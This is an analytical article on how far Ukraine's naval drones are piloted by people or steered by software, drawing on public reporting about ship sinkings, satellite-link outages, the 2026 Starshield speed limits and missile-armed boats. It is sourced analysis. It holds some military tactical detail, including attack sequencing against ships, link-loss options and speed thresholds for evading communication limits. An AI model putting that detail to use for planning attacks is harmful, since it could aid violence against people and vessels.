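This attack is the hardest of the three to imagine without people at the controls. The ship was in the Kerch Strait and tried to escape among merchant vessels. Thirteen told NV that "one moment, you're staring at its stern", and a few seconds later the ship had turned 90 degrees. Whoever or whatever steered the boats had to keep following it among other vessels while its shape on the screen changed with every turn. Neither NV nor The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Russian Ship's Desperate Attempt to Fight Off Drone Boats* reports that a boat hit a merchant vessel.

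The Maritime Executive compared the Ukrainian footage with a video apparently filmed from a merchant ship. In that video, the *Sergei Kotov* still has power and is trying to outrun the boats, one of which is clearly visible. The Ukrainian footage shows the first boat chasing the ship from behind. According to military intelligence, the boats hit the left side, the right side and the stern.

The other three boats were damaged but stayed afloat, and Russian aircraft later found and destroyed them. The boats' operators either could not detonate them remotely or decided not to.

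The crew almost certainly chose the target. The hunt lasted almost two days, so they must have received fresh reports on the ship and changed the boats' course to match.

### Who gave each boat its task

The three attacks roughly follow a sequence that a member of the Magura's development team described to Ukrainska Pravda. The boats first try to immobilise the ship, usually by hitting the engines. They then strike the most vulnerable part of the hull. If this opens a hole, pilots drive more boats into it, where an explosion does far more damage than it would against an intact side. Finally, someone watches the ship sink.

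Stopping the ship first matters because the boats are not much faster than some of their targets. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, a Magura is about six knots (11 km/h) faster than a ship like the *Ivanovets*. A boat one kilometre behind would need more than five minutes to catch up, under fire the whole time. TWZ lists top speeds of 42 knots for the boat and up to 41 for the ship, and at those speeds the chase would take about half an hour. Once the ship stops, a boat travelling at 42 knots covers the same kilometre in 46 seconds. A stationary ship is also much easier to hit in a particular place, which the pilots must do to hit the same hole twice.

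Thirteen has since described the start of an attack differently. In Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *The first drone is a "bully"* (2024), he says it doesn't matter where the first boat hits, because it only has to start a fight. Perhaps the tactics changed during 2024, or by "first strike" the developer meant the first one that mattered. In the Russian account of the *Tsezar Kunikov*, four boats drew the crew's fire before one reached the stern.

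People seem to assign the boats' tasks before the mission. Kyiv Post reports that each boat in a group has its own task, and the developer said that intelligence determines which part of the hull to hit. According to NV, the unit has recruited shipbuilding specialists who look for weak spots in Russian ships and simulate attacks on them. Operators from military intelligence and the SBU have sat in the same room before a mission and refused to tell each other where they were sending their boats.

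However, the plan has to change during an attack. If the boat meant to hit the engines sinks on the way in, another has to take over. Borets wants quick decisions when a plan fails, but he also said that commanders should not interfere while the operators can follow it. He was talking about choosing where to go, as with the *Tsezar Kunikov*, and may not have meant the order of attack. His comments are still the closest thing on record to an explanation of who authorises what. In his account, operators carry out an approved plan, and their superiors step in when it fails.

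The number of pilots an attack needs is unknown. If ten boats have fewer than ten pilots, some boats must be on autopilot while the pilots steer others. The reported sequence would allow this, because boats that strike in turn don't all need steering at once. A small team could manage nine boats in 20 minutes, or about one every two minutes, if the other boats circled or waited at a distance. The two hits ten seconds apart in the *Ivanovets* video would have needed at least two pilots, unless the editors cut the time between them. Pilots could therefore have steered every final run even if software steered most of the boats at any given moment.

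### What "often" leaves open

The word "often" comes from CNN's reporters, who were summarising what the pilot told them. He may have mentioned exceptions, or they may just have been careful. Business Insider retold the interview without the word, saying that the pilot takes control for the final approach. NV, which had its own interview, also reported without qualification that soldiers operate the boats directly in the attack phase.

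If there were exceptions, these are the likeliest:

- The target was not moving. A crew can store the position of a moored ship as the last waypoint, just as it can with a bridge. In November 2023, up to five Maguras sank two landing craft in a harbour near Chornomorske in Crimea, according to Kyiv Post, and a stored route might have been enough for some of them.
- The pilot used a target lock. After the pilot had selected a ship on the screen, software would have kept the boat pointed at it.
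- The connection failed during the final run, and the boat carried on without a pilot.

In all three cases a person would already have chosen the target, so the uncertainty over "often" affects only who steers at the end. The *Sergei Kotov* turned sharply among other ships, which would have made a stored position useless, and Thirteen described staring at its stern, so manual steering is by far the most likely explanation. The *Ivanovets* was also moving at speed when the boats hit it. Some of the boats in either attack could have used a target lock, but there is no evidence that any did.

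### Automatic tracking

The idea of a target lock comes from sales material. A 2023 leaflet from the arms exporter SpetsTechnoExport lists the Magura V5's size, speed, range and radio links, but not tracking or swarming. Felstead reported that the brochure at the Paris exhibition in June 2024 added automatic target tracking through the camera unit on the foredeck. Ukrainian officials there declined to discuss the boat in detail. Savage's *Eurosatory 2024*, which covered the same exhibit for Janes, mentioned the camera but not tracking. A year later, military intelligence included both "swarming" and "automatic target tracking" among the V5 features it disclosed, according to Miroshnychenko (2025) in *Swarming and shooting down aircraft*.

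Either the developers added tracking between the two exhibitions or the exporter left it out of the earlier leaflet. If they added it in spring 2024, it came too late to be used in the three sinkings.

This kind of tracking may also involve less autonomy than the term suggests. A person typically marks an object in the camera picture, and the software looks for the same shape in each new frame and turns the camera to keep it in the centre. This helps on a small boat in waves, where the pilot could otherwise lose sight of the ship every few seconds. But the boat would home in on the ship by itself only if the developers had connected the tracker to the steering, and neither Felstead nor Miroshnychenko reports that they have. Thirteen mentions joysticks and dodging gunfire when describing the attacks, but not a tracker.

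### Swarms and boats that "surround" a ship

In robotics, a swarm usually means a group of machines that coordinate without a person directing each one. Writers on the Black Sea mostly use the word for several boats that attack together. Felstead treats the infrared videos of group attacks as proof that the Magura can conduct "swarm operations". dev.ua's *Ukrainian developers have trained Magura V5 marine drones to operate together* describes a "swarm" of decoys that overloads Russian defences so that the explosive boats can get through. Both uses of the word require only a large number of boats. Military intelligence may mean something more advanced by "swarming", but it gave no details.

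*Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*, a news summary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, goes much further and claims that three to five Maguras "can surround target vessels autonomously" before people detonate them from a console. The summary cites the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which published the original article by Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute in Washington.

Clark wrote in *Sea Drones in the Russia-Ukraine War Inspire New Tactics* that a group of about three to five boats "likely moves autonomously to a location near the potential target". Operators would then wait for a good moment and attack from several angles, using remote control and the boats' video. The summary omits "likely" and applies the autonomy to the encirclement instead of the journey. It is careless elsewhere too, giving the Sea Baby a range of 60 miles, less than a tenth of the SBU's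 figure.

Clark's own version agrees with Thirteen's, but it is an analyst's inference, not a crew's report, and it involves only half as many boats as the attacks of early 2024. His article describes boats attacking on their own only in a proposal for defending Taiwan, where they would use recognition algorithms to find ships and coordinate their attacks. No combat account from Group 13 supports the claim about autonomous encirclement.

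In an SBU announcement in October 2025, Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych said that the newest Sea Babies have AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting, according to Euronews (2025). OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Enabled Sea Drones in Black Sea Attacks* (2025), a machine-written entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, then similarly treated past strikes by Sea Babies as harm from "AI-enabled military systems".

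The SBU's announcement of its new Sea Baby drones is poor evidence that software steers the boats in attacks on ships. Officials at the demonstration said that people pilot the boats remotely from one of the SBU's control vans, UNB reported. According to The Kyiv Independent's *SBU reveals next-gen Sea Baby naval drones*, the automatic aiming system belongs to the version with a machine-gun turret, so it plays no part in an explosive boat's final run. The SBU did say that the new generation had already been used in the attack of 3 June 2025 on the Kerch Bridge (Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU demonstrates new generation of legendary Sea Baby maritime drones*), but attacking a known bridge doesn't require software that can tell friend from foe.

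### Ports and tankers, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Group 13 was running out of warships to attack. In Militarnyi's *Russia has no significant capabilities to use naval drones*, Thirteen said that Russian ships went no further than 20 miles from their easternmost bases. His unit had previously considered only navy ships, but its people had decided to go after small patrol boats too. These are harder for both pilots and software to recognize, since a small patrol boat can look much like a civilian one.

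Newer accounts of attacks on harbours, which involve floating barriers, support the older ones. Thirteen told Ukrainska Pravda and other media in December 2025 that operators look for the weakest point in a barrier and jump the boat over it at speed. Boats got into Vuzka Bay in Crimea this way and destroyed several Russian speedboats at their berths. Because the berths don't move, stored waypoints could have guided the boats for most of the trip, but finding a weak point and hitting it fast enough seems to require a pilot.

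Ukrainian boats have also struck tankers of the "shadow fleet", which Russia uses to get around sanctions, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $50,000 naval drones are hunting Russia's Black Sea fleet*. A tanker is larger, slower and less agile than a patrol ship, so it would be easier for software to follow. Euromaidan Press describes the shift to these targets but does not say who steered the boats.

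The same gap exists for the attacks on Sochi in September 2026. Ukrainian boats entered the port on 3 September and attacked the offshore support vessel *Nefrit*. One hit its left side, and another exploded before reaching it, probably because of Russian gunfire, according to The Maritime Executive's *30 Reported Injured in USV Attack on Port of Sochi*. Six days later, Russian officials blamed naval drones for an attack on the city's waterfront that injured as many as 30 people. Analysts placed one explosion at a beachfront by a hotel, about 900 metres from the commercial port. Ukraine had not claimed the attack when The Maritime Executive reported it. If a boat did hit the beachfront, a pilot may have aimed it there, or it may have gone off course because of damage or jamming. Bystanders' videos can't show which happened, although the two explanations imply very different degrees of human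 control.

The best candidate for an attack without a pilot is an underwater drone's strike on a submarine in Novorossiysk, which the SBU showed in released footage. Sutton concluded from the video that the drone would have had to approach the harbour entrance from the opposite side and then turn sharply back to get in, according to NV's *Analyst explains how Ukrainian underwater drone struck Russian Kilo-class submarine*. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so a pilot could have watched live video only if the drone kept an antenna above the surface or trailed a cable. The drone may well have followed a stored route, including the turn, to a submarine whose berth the planners already knew. In that case, software would have steered the whole way, but people would have set the route and picked the target before launch.

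## What happened when the satellite link failed

A satellite outage tests a sea drone's autonomy by removing the operator mid-mission. A drone that could pick out a ship and hit it alone would hardly be affected. The test is rough because whatever cut the link may also have jammed satellite navigation, and a boat may stop because its makers programmed it to, even if it could have continued. The two clearest cases date from 2022 and 2023, so they are better evidence about the early boats than about today's.

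### Sevastopol, September 2022

The SBU and the navy sent crude boats to Sevastopol on the night of 16–17 September 2022. Some sank on the way or blew up by themselves. Five, each carrying 108 kg of TNT, got to within 70 km of the frigate *Admiral Makarov* before the operators lost their connection. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the frigate was then an hour to an hour and a half away, which implies the boats were travelling at 47–70 km/h. The team tried to turn the boats round, and two came back.

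Accounts of the cause differ. A member of the team told Ukrainska Pravda that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, had disabled the satellites. Mykhailo Fedorov, a deputy prime minister who was in the command bunker, tried to change Musk's mind, and US officials said they couldn't put pressure on a private firm. Further down, the same article attributes the failure to Musk's refusal to enable the service in Crimea. The newspaper's later article on the Magura cites sanctions, which kept Starlink from working in Crimea. Musk wrote on X in September 2023 that SpaceX had not switched anything off. He said the area had no active coverage and that he had turned down an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol.

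Most of these accounts are compatible. Sanctions could explain why there was no coverage, and Musk could then have refused to make an exception. Only the claim that he disabled a working service conflicts with the rest. What the operators saw can't settle whether he did, because a boat loses its connection just as suddenly when it leaves a covered area as when someone switches off its service.

The frigate was in Sevastopol, so stored waypoints might have brought the boats to the harbour mouth without an operator. The team tried to recall the boats instead. Either the boats could not find and hit a particular ship by themselves, or nobody trusted them to do so.

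It is unclear how two of the boats got home. The June 2022 prototype had Starlink as its only channel, and if the September boats were the same, the team had no other way to send them commands. They may have turned back automatically or been close enough to the edge of the coverage for the operators to reach them again.

In the second raid, six weeks later, jamming cut off GPS and most communications inside the harbour, but the operators kept steering by camera. When the minesweeper *Ivan Golubets* appeared on screen in one of the bays, they were immediately ordered to attack it. The poor connection made navigation harder, but the crew still chose the target.

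### The *Ivan Khurs*, May 2023

The pursuit of the intelligence ship *Ivan Khurs* is a better test because the link failed both on the way and at the last moment. The boats still reached the ship, about 120 km north-east of the Bosphorus, after a voyage of over 500 km. According to Borets of military intelligence, bad weather delayed the start and the connection dropped repeatedly during the voyage.

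Then the link failed again, with the ship nearly 100 metres away. "We couldn't see anything", Borets told Ukrainska Pravda, and the operators couldn't control the boats. The Russian crew began to fight the boats off. After the connection returned, the operators followed the ship for about six hours, hoping the crew would run out of ammunition, but the Russians were still firing at around seven in the morning.

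At its top speed of 42 knots (78 km/h), a Magura V5 covers 100 metres in under five seconds. If the ship was moving directly away at 20 knots, the boat would have needed about nine seconds to close that distance. The attack failed at that point and had to start again, which suggests that the boat could not complete it alone.

The simplest explanation is that the boats had no automatic homing in May 2023. Military intelligence's sales brochure first mentioned target tracking a year later, so a boat without a pilot probably could not aim itself at a target.

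The boats might also have had some homing ability that a safety rule overrode. If the makers had programmed them to stop when they lost the signal, they would have stopped 100 metres short even if their software could have guided them to the target. Borets does not describe what the boats did while the signal was out, so his account doesn't rule this out.

The ship's movements could also explain a miss, but less well, because they could more easily account for one boat missing than for a whole group losing its chance at once. A ship at 20 knots travels about 47 metres, or about half the length of the *Ivan Khurs*, in the time a boat needs to cover its last 100 metres. A boat aimed at the middle of the ship's side might still have clipped the stern, but a boat coming from behind would have had a much narrower target and could have missed after a small turn.

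The link may have failed so close to the ship because the Russians were jamming it. A jammer's signal is about a hundred times as strong at 100 metres as at one kilometre, although a satellite antenna that points upwards picks up less of a signal coming from the side. But the connection had already failed several times far from the ship, so poor coverage is at least as likely.

Borets called the attack his department's first successful strike and said that the boats "still managed to reach" the ship, although some had run out of fuel and others were damaged. Sutton considers the attack a failure. Their disagreement matters less for the question of control, because any hit came after the operators had their picture back. The boats survived repeated dropouts in transit, most likely because the autopilot kept following its waypoints, but one dropout next to the ship was enough to spoil the attack.

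### Stop, carry on or turn back

What a vehicle does when its operator's signal disappears is its link-loss behaviour, and somebody has to choose it before launch. The main options each have a cost:

- **Stop.** The boat stays where the crew last saw it, which makes it easier to find when the link returns. But it is also an easy target, and the enemy may capture it.
- **Carry on.** During transit this is usually sensible, because the next waypoint is still valid. In an attack, a boat at 78 km/h that holds its last heading and misses will be 1.3 km away a minute later, possibly among civilian ships.
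- **Turn back.** This may save the boat and takes it away from the jamming, but it gives up the attack. A boat that has used more than half its fuel can't get home.

The best setting for a lost link depends on the stage of the mission. For instance, a boat could keep following its route if the link dropped in open water but stop if the link dropped near a port. No maker or unit has published the settings for the Magura or the Sea Baby.

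The outages provide only hints about what the boats do when they lose the link. Two boats came back from Sevastopol. The boats near the *Ivan Khurs* were still close enough to resume the chase, so they could have either stopped or carried on briefly. On film, a boat that stops by design looks the same as one that has broken down, so some of the boats that Sutton thinks failed in the attacks of May and June 2023 may have been waiting for a signal.

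### The Starshield speed limits of 2026

In 2026, speed limits on Starlink terminals became a new cause of link failure. A terminal measures its own position, so the network can refuse service to one that exceeds a set speed. The first limits took effect early that year to stop Russian units from guiding attack drones through Starlink, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, the military service.

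Ordinary Starlink terminals lose their connection at speeds averaging over 70 km/h, according to Kirill Lyukov, who runs the uncrewed technology department at the Prytula Foundation, a charity that supports Ukraine's forces. Special accounts identify Ukrainian military users and exempt them from this limit (Militarnyi, *Restrictions on Starlink*, 2026).

On the night of 14 October those accounts stopped giving full protection. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit* has the most detailed timeline. Terminals had previously stayed connected at nearly 470 km/h. Operators noticed the first failures at 1:43 a.m., and later analysis put the limit at 60 km/h. By 8:13 p.m. the limit had risen to 161 km/h (100 mph).

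Other reports gave different speed thresholds. Safronov (2026), in *Starshield Connectivity Begins Dropping on Ukrainian Drones at Speeds Above 72 km/h*, reported thresholds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the platform carrying the terminal. At least three units told the Prytula Foundation that they regularly lost the link at 75 km/h. According to the news aggregator h.ua's *SpaceX обмежила швидкість Starlink для ЗСУ* (2026), an airborne corps fighting near Huliaipole found that the link could drop for 10–20 seconds at 110–120 km/h.

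UNITED24 Media offers a good explanation for the spread in reported speeds. Terminals kept working for two or three minutes after they exceeded the speed limit, so a drone that was still accelerating might have reached 110 km/h before its pilot lost contact. Meduza reports a different order of events, with a limit of 160 km/h first and 60–80 km/h the next day. The timeline with exact times, published after the limits had ended, is probably more reliable.

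### Who ordered the limits

Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). They said Pentagon leaders received a message that the service for Ukraine's military needed to be slowed. President Donald Trump was pressing Kyiv at the time to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior US official denied that Trump had ever asked for the service to be slowed, but the White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether somebody else in the administration had.

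Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits are up to the military or the president. *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (h.ua, 2026) reports that the White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction" and that Republican senator Thom Tillis announced an investigation into the Pentagon's role.

The failure could have been a malfunction. Lyukov did not rule out a software fault, and the early failures at around 75 km/h resemble the ordinary speed limit, as if the network had stopped recognising the military accounts. But someone could also have caused this deliberately. The officials' testimony is stronger evidence than the speed thresholds, and a senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that Kyiv had also heard from Washington that it was a White House decision.

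Trump claimed that the Starlink limits had been lifted while they were still in place, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims* (2026). On 24 October President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that service was back to its earlier speed, but on 12 November he reported several days of new disruption and a limit of 161 km/h along the front and over occupied land. Cook (2026) reported in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that SpaceX denied imposing any restrictions and blamed a technical issue, an explanation Zelenskyy did not believe.

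The exact area where the November limit applied is less clear. In tests, the defence ministry and the armed forces found the limit over occupied territory but not over land Ukraine holds, while military sources complained of trouble near the front, according to h.ua's *Обмеження Starshield ускладнюють перехоплення російських дронів поблизу фронту* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the complaints came from units that fly drones across the front line. By 27 November, Zelenskyy was describing service as normal over government-held land but still limited over occupied land (h.ua's *Зеленський про роботу Starshield і обмеження*, 2026).

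*Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Musk says he restricted only Starlink, the civilian service. On 6 December, *Доступ украинских военных к Starshield остался ограниченным* (Lenta.ru, 2026), a Russian report citing the state agency TASS, quoted Zelenskyy as telling the American channel Newsmax that the Ukrainian military's access to Starshield remained limited.

### Boats and ground robots under the limits

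The limits affected fast aircraft most. For boats, it depends on which threshold applied and whether the boat was cruising or sprinting.

| Vehicle | Speed | Above 60 km/h? | Above 72 km/h? | Above 161 km/h? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magura V5, cruising | 41–45 km/h | no | no | no |
| Magura V5, maximum | 78–101 km/h | yes | yes | no |
| Magura V7, maximum | at least 72 km/h | yes | borderline | no |
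| Mamai, maximum | 110 km/h | yes | yes | no |
| Ground robot crossing 32 km in five hours | about 6 km/h | no | no | no |

No boat in the table comes close to 161 km/h, so only the first day's limit, which lasted about 18 and a half hours, could have mattered at sea. Even under that limit, a boat on autopilot could have crossed the Black Sea without losing the link, because cruising speed is well below 60 km/h.

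Even an attack might have worked if the crew had approached slowly and saved the sprint for the end. If the delay of two to three minutes also applied to boats, a Magura that accelerated to 78 km/h would have travelled 2.6–3.9 km before its operator lost the picture. But in a half-hour chase after a fast ship like the *Ivanovets*, the link would have dropped long before the end.

A speed limit is a poor defence against boats. The limits of early 2026 were meant for Russian aerial drones, and a Russian boat with an illicit terminal, like those The Maritime Executive reported on, would have stayed below them while cruising at 40 km/h. Denying service by account or area would work better.

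There is no documented effect on a Ukrainian sea drone or ground robot. Safronov reports that the limits complicated frontline logistics, but that could refer to aerial cargo drones, and the article names no ground robot. A robot moving at walking pace should not have had its own terminal affected by the limits. It could still have been affected indirectly if it depended on a faster aircraft as a radio relay, since Safronov lists relay drones among the missions affected.

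Effects in the air are better documented, but not all were large. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, found that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77% to about 74%, according to NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). UNITED24 Media reports that successful strikes on Russian supply routes and vehicles fell significantly on the first day, but gives no figure. Andrii Biletskyi, commander of the Third Army Corps, said the changes affected military operations only briefly, according to Cook.

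Most boats and ground robots probably never lost contact with their operators under the 2026 limits, so the limits hardly tested whether these vehicles could fight alone. The absence of reported failures therefore doesn't show that they could.

### Which link works off Russia's coast?

Lyukov told Militarnyi that Starlink has never been available to Ukrainian forces on Russian territory, and Georgy Trishkin, a spaceflight commentator, made the same point in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). ISW therefore did not expect the limits to hinder strikes inside Russia, according to 24 Канал's *На удари по Росії не вплине* (2026).

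Yet Ukrainian boats have attacked Novorossiysk and, more recently, Sochi. The operators evidently had live pictures from Novorossiysk in August 2023, when a Mamai boat hit the landing ship *Olenegorsky Gornyak*. A person involved in the mission told Ukrainska Pravda about a video of the operators in their bunker, shouting that they could see a ship and that it was "definitely a warship". This is the best evidence that the boats had some link there, without which software would have had to steer the final run.

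No official has publicly explained how the pictures got out. There are a few plausible ways:

- Starlink might work over the water even if it doesn't on land. The reports refer to Russian territory, and none says where the coverage ends at sea. Novorossiysk lies at the head of a bay, however, so a boat there has land on both sides.
- Another satellite network could have carried the video. After the raids of 2022 the SBU gave its boats a completely different communication system, and Ukrainska Pravda puts the cost of such systems at more than $300,000 each, far more than a Starlink terminal. The Kymeta antenna on the Magura V5 that Russia recovered could have served the same purpose.
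- The boat could have used Russia's mobile network. Trishkin told The Insider that aerial drones do this with Russian SIM cards once they lose Starlink near the border. The recovered Magura also had a mobile router, though Russia could block this route by switching off mobile data near a port.

A second satellite network seems the most likely main link, with the mobile network as a backup near shore. A direct radio link is the least likely, because Novorossiysk is hundreds of kilometres from Ukrainian-held land, too far even for an airborne relay.

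The answer may also have changed since 2023, and accounts of the Sochi attacks of September 2026 don't mention the link.

### More links, or software that needs none

A vehicle that loses its satellite link can either switch to a backup link, which keeps a person in control, or rely on onboard autonomy to operate without that person for a while. After September 2022, both Ukrainian services chose backup links. The Magura's developers set out to end their dependence on Starlink and, according to Ukrainska Pravda, succeeded. The recovered boat still carried two Starlink antennas, so this presumably means that a Magura still uses Starlink but can operate without it.

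Extra links help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three channels were down 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down at the same time only 0.1% of the time. The advantage disappears if one cause, such as a very strong jammer, disables every channel at once.

The choices in October 2026 were mostly about links too:

- The defence ministry reviewed its backup channels, according to Safronov.
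- Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser, said that Kyiv was discussing either an end to the limit or a switch to a more expensive package for aircraft (EconoTimes' *Ukraine Says Starshield Speed Limit Disrupted Drone Missions* (2026)).
- A drone battalion of the 59th Brigade told Militarnyi that "we all knew that sooner or later this day would come" and pointed to systems that don't need Starlink.
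- Wild Hornets, which makes interceptor drones, began to rethink its plans for air-launched interceptors. Its spokesman also mentioned interest in the European operator Eutelsat, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine’s Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors*.

The products named in these reports all fly. No maker of boats or ground robots has said publicly that it changed a design because of the 2026 limits. Replacing Starlink would also be difficult, since *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink* (Altman, 2026) says the alternatives have "massive drawbacks".

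This difficulty is the main reason to think that unreliable links will push the makers towards autonomy. A backup link costs money and may fail along with the main one, but a vehicle that doesn't need a link can keep operating when both are jammed or switched off. The Russian drone that struck the Zaporizhzhia petrol station had no antennas, which shows that this is already possible in the air.

Sea drones' autopilots already handle dropouts in open water. Near a target, the gap may be short. The crew steering a boat at the *Ivan Khurs* lost the picture five to nine seconds before reaching the ship. In a 20-second dropout, as long as the longest the airborne corps reported, a boat moving at 78 km/h would travel only 430 metres. A target lock could bridge such a gap once an operator had picked the ship.

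A boat that lost its link before anyone had chosen a target would need much more than the ability to recognise a type of ship. On the way to Novorossiysk in August 2023, the operators saw a tanker and asked to attack it. The head of the mission refused, because hitting a tanker in neutral waters would make Ukraine look like a terrorist, and told them to find a target in the port. A day after the strike on the landing ship, a Mamai hit another tanker, the *Sig*, which Ukraine considered a legitimate target because it supplied Russia's defence ministry. To tell the two cases apart, software would have had to identify the individual ship and determine whom it served, unless a person had supplied that information before the link failed.

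## Boats that carry guns, missiles and aircraft

A pilot who rams a ship with a sea drone aims by steering, because the boat is the weapon. On a boat that carries a gun, a missile or a small aircraft, steering and aiming are separate jobs, so one person can steer while another aims, and software can take over either job without affecting the other.

Ukraine first armed its boats this way to defend them against Russian aircraft, but has since used the armed boats to seek out targets. In *Naujas Rusijos siaubas*, a Lithuanian reprint of their New York Times report of 30 September, Varenikova and Kulish (2026) describe boats with surface-to-air missiles and boats that bring small drones closer to their targets. The headline calls them miniature aircraft carriers.

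Some of these boats don't seem to be built for ramming. Plunkett noticed in *Ukrainian unmanned surface vessels down Russian fast jets* that the Magura V7 had no visible impact fuzes around its bow, which suggests it carries no warhead for use against ships.

### Helicopters, 31 December 2024

Group 13 fired R-73 missiles from a Magura V5 at Russian Mi-8 helicopters near Cape Tarkhankut, in western Crimea. Ukrainian military intelligence first said it had destroyed one helicopter and damaged another, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine says Magura V5 USV downed Russian Mi-8 helicopter with adapted AAM*. A week later, The Week's *'They didn't even realise we hit them'* (2025) retold the unit commander's version, in which a third helicopter returned to base damaged. The agency later said it had shot down two. It also published an intercepted radio message in which a Russian pilot mentions "a water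 launch", which supports the claim that a missile was fired from a boat but doesn't establish how many helicopters were hit.

The R-73 is a Soviet missile made for fighter aircraft. Its heat-sensitive seeker can detect a target 300 m to 15 km away, but Rozouvan doubts that a missile launched from sea level can fly as far as one launched from a fighter at altitude.

The agency's video shows a helicopter in the boat's cross-hairs. Either an operator or a tracking program must have kept the camera on it. In Komersant's *Naval Drones vs. Aviation*, the analyst Svitan says that Ukrainian engineers built a guidance system and gyroscopic stabilisation for these missiles. Stabilisation makes aiming easier by cancelling out the boat's rolling, but it does not select targets.

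### Two fighters, 2 May 2025

Three Magura V7s took part in the attack on the Su-30 fighters, and two fired, Budanov said in The War Zone's *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats* (2025). The first jet came down about 50 km west of Novorossiysk, and a civilian ship rescued its crew. The second reportedly fell over Crimea, and both crew members died.

The evidence is much better for the first jet. Military intelligence released a video of the hit, and Russian commentators, including the blogger Rybar (quoted by gCaptain), confirmed the loss. Budanov said there were no images of the second hit. Varenikova (2025) writes in *Ukraine Says It Has Stepped Up Its Drone Game, Again* that independent analysts also credited the boats with two jets, but the Russian commentators confirmed only one.

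Varenikova's report has the most detail from the crews. An officer with the call sign "Xena" said that the missile boats had accompanied a larger group of sea drones, and that planning a mission can take up to a month. Another operator said the V7 can wait in open water for days before ambushing a fighter jet. Vladislav Shurygin, a Russian military expert, likewise wrote that the Ukrainians had lured the first jet out.

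People had therefore chosen the place and the kind of target long before any particular jet appeared. The decision to fire had to be quick, because a fighter at 900 km/h covers 10 km in 40 seconds. An operator watching live video could fire in that time, although a 20-second dropout would use up half of it. None of the participants has said publicly who fired, or whether the boat could have launched a missile by itself.

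The type of missile took a month to establish. Rybar named the R-73, while the agency's photographs showed the AIM-9M, an older version of the American Sidewinder. In June, Budanov said in The War Zone's *AIM-9X Being Used By Ukraine’s Drone Boats To Engage Russian Jets* that it was the newer AIM-9X.

The missile type affects how much aiming depends on steering. The AIM-9M has a narrow view straight ahead, and the V7's launch rails seem to tilt up but not sideways, so someone would have had to turn the whole boat towards the jet, much as in a ramming attack. If the seeker's view were 3 degrees wide, it would cover only about 260 m at a distance of 5 km, and a moderate wave could tip the boat enough to move the jet out of view. The AIM-9X can look well off to the side, so the boat needs only a rough heading.

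The V7s attacked two more Su-30s on 6 June 2025. One jet released flares and got away. Budanov did not know what had happened to the other, because the boat had begun to withdraw after firing. Other Maguras, armed with machine guns, protected the missile boats in case Russian patrol craft approached.

### What a heat-seeking missile does alone

In a typical launch, people and the missile divide the work as follows:

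1. An operator turns the boat or the missile towards an aircraft until the seeker detects its heat.
2. The operator decides whether this is the right aircraft and fires.
3. The seeker measures how fast the direction to the aircraft is changing, and the missile turns *N* times as fast, where *N* is usually between 3 and 5. If the direction changes by 2 degrees a second and *N* is 4, the missile turns by 8 degrees a second. Once the direction stops changing while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course.
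4. A fuze sets off the warhead when the missile is close enough.

A person makes the decisions in the first two steps and usually has no part in the rest. At an average of 600 metres a second, the missile would cover 5 km in about eight seconds. Losing the satellite link during those seconds would not affect the missile, which is a large advantage over a boat that needs a pilot until it hits the ship.

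This division is decades old. The Sidewinder entered service in the 1950s, and such missiles count as "in the loop" under the US definition. Software that chose its own targets would also have to do the first two steps. It would search an area, decide which objects there it may attack, and fire. A seeker only follows a source of heat, with no information about whose aircraft it is following or why that aircraft is there. It also operates by itself for only a few seconds, within a few kilometres of sky. A boat that searched for targets by itself might operate for days and meet fishing boats, merchant ships and rescue helicopters.

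The difference isn't absolute. A seeker can switch from its target to something hotter, which is how flares work, and in a crowded sky that might be another aircraft. Some versions of the AIM-9X can also lock on after launch. According to UNITED24 Media, they do this through Link 16, a military data network that can send the missile information about where its target is. The missile then finds the aircraft in flight, but a person or system has still directed it towards a particular one. Budanov did not specify the version, and there is no evidence that the Maguras carry Link 16.

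The missile alone also doesn't show whether a person or the boat chooses the target. If engineers programmed a V7 to fire whenever the missile's seeker detected heat, the boat would be choosing its own targets with the same missile. Who is in control depends on what happens before the launch, which the videos cannot show.

### Small aircraft launched at sea

A drone carrier adds a second vehicle with its own route and pilot. When Ukrainian marines first used Barracuda boats this way, near Zaliznyi Port in the Kherson region, Russian forces used four Lancet attack drones to destroy one boat, but the others reached their launch point. Kramarchuk reports in *For the first time, the Ukrainian Armed Forces have struck Russian forces* that the marines carried out more reconnaissance before the FPV drones attacked. The marines could therefore check or even choose the targets after the boats had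 arrived.

Group 13's first attempts were less successful. In June 2025, its Maguras launched FPV drones at a Russian-held gas platform, but Budanov admitted to The War Zone that this "did not have a good effect". An FPV drone launched from one of the navy's carrier boats destroyed a Ka-27 helicopter in early March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *A boat with no crew just shot down a Shahed* (2026). The 412th Nemesis Brigade shot down that Shahed in April, using a boat that apparently carried an interceptor drone.

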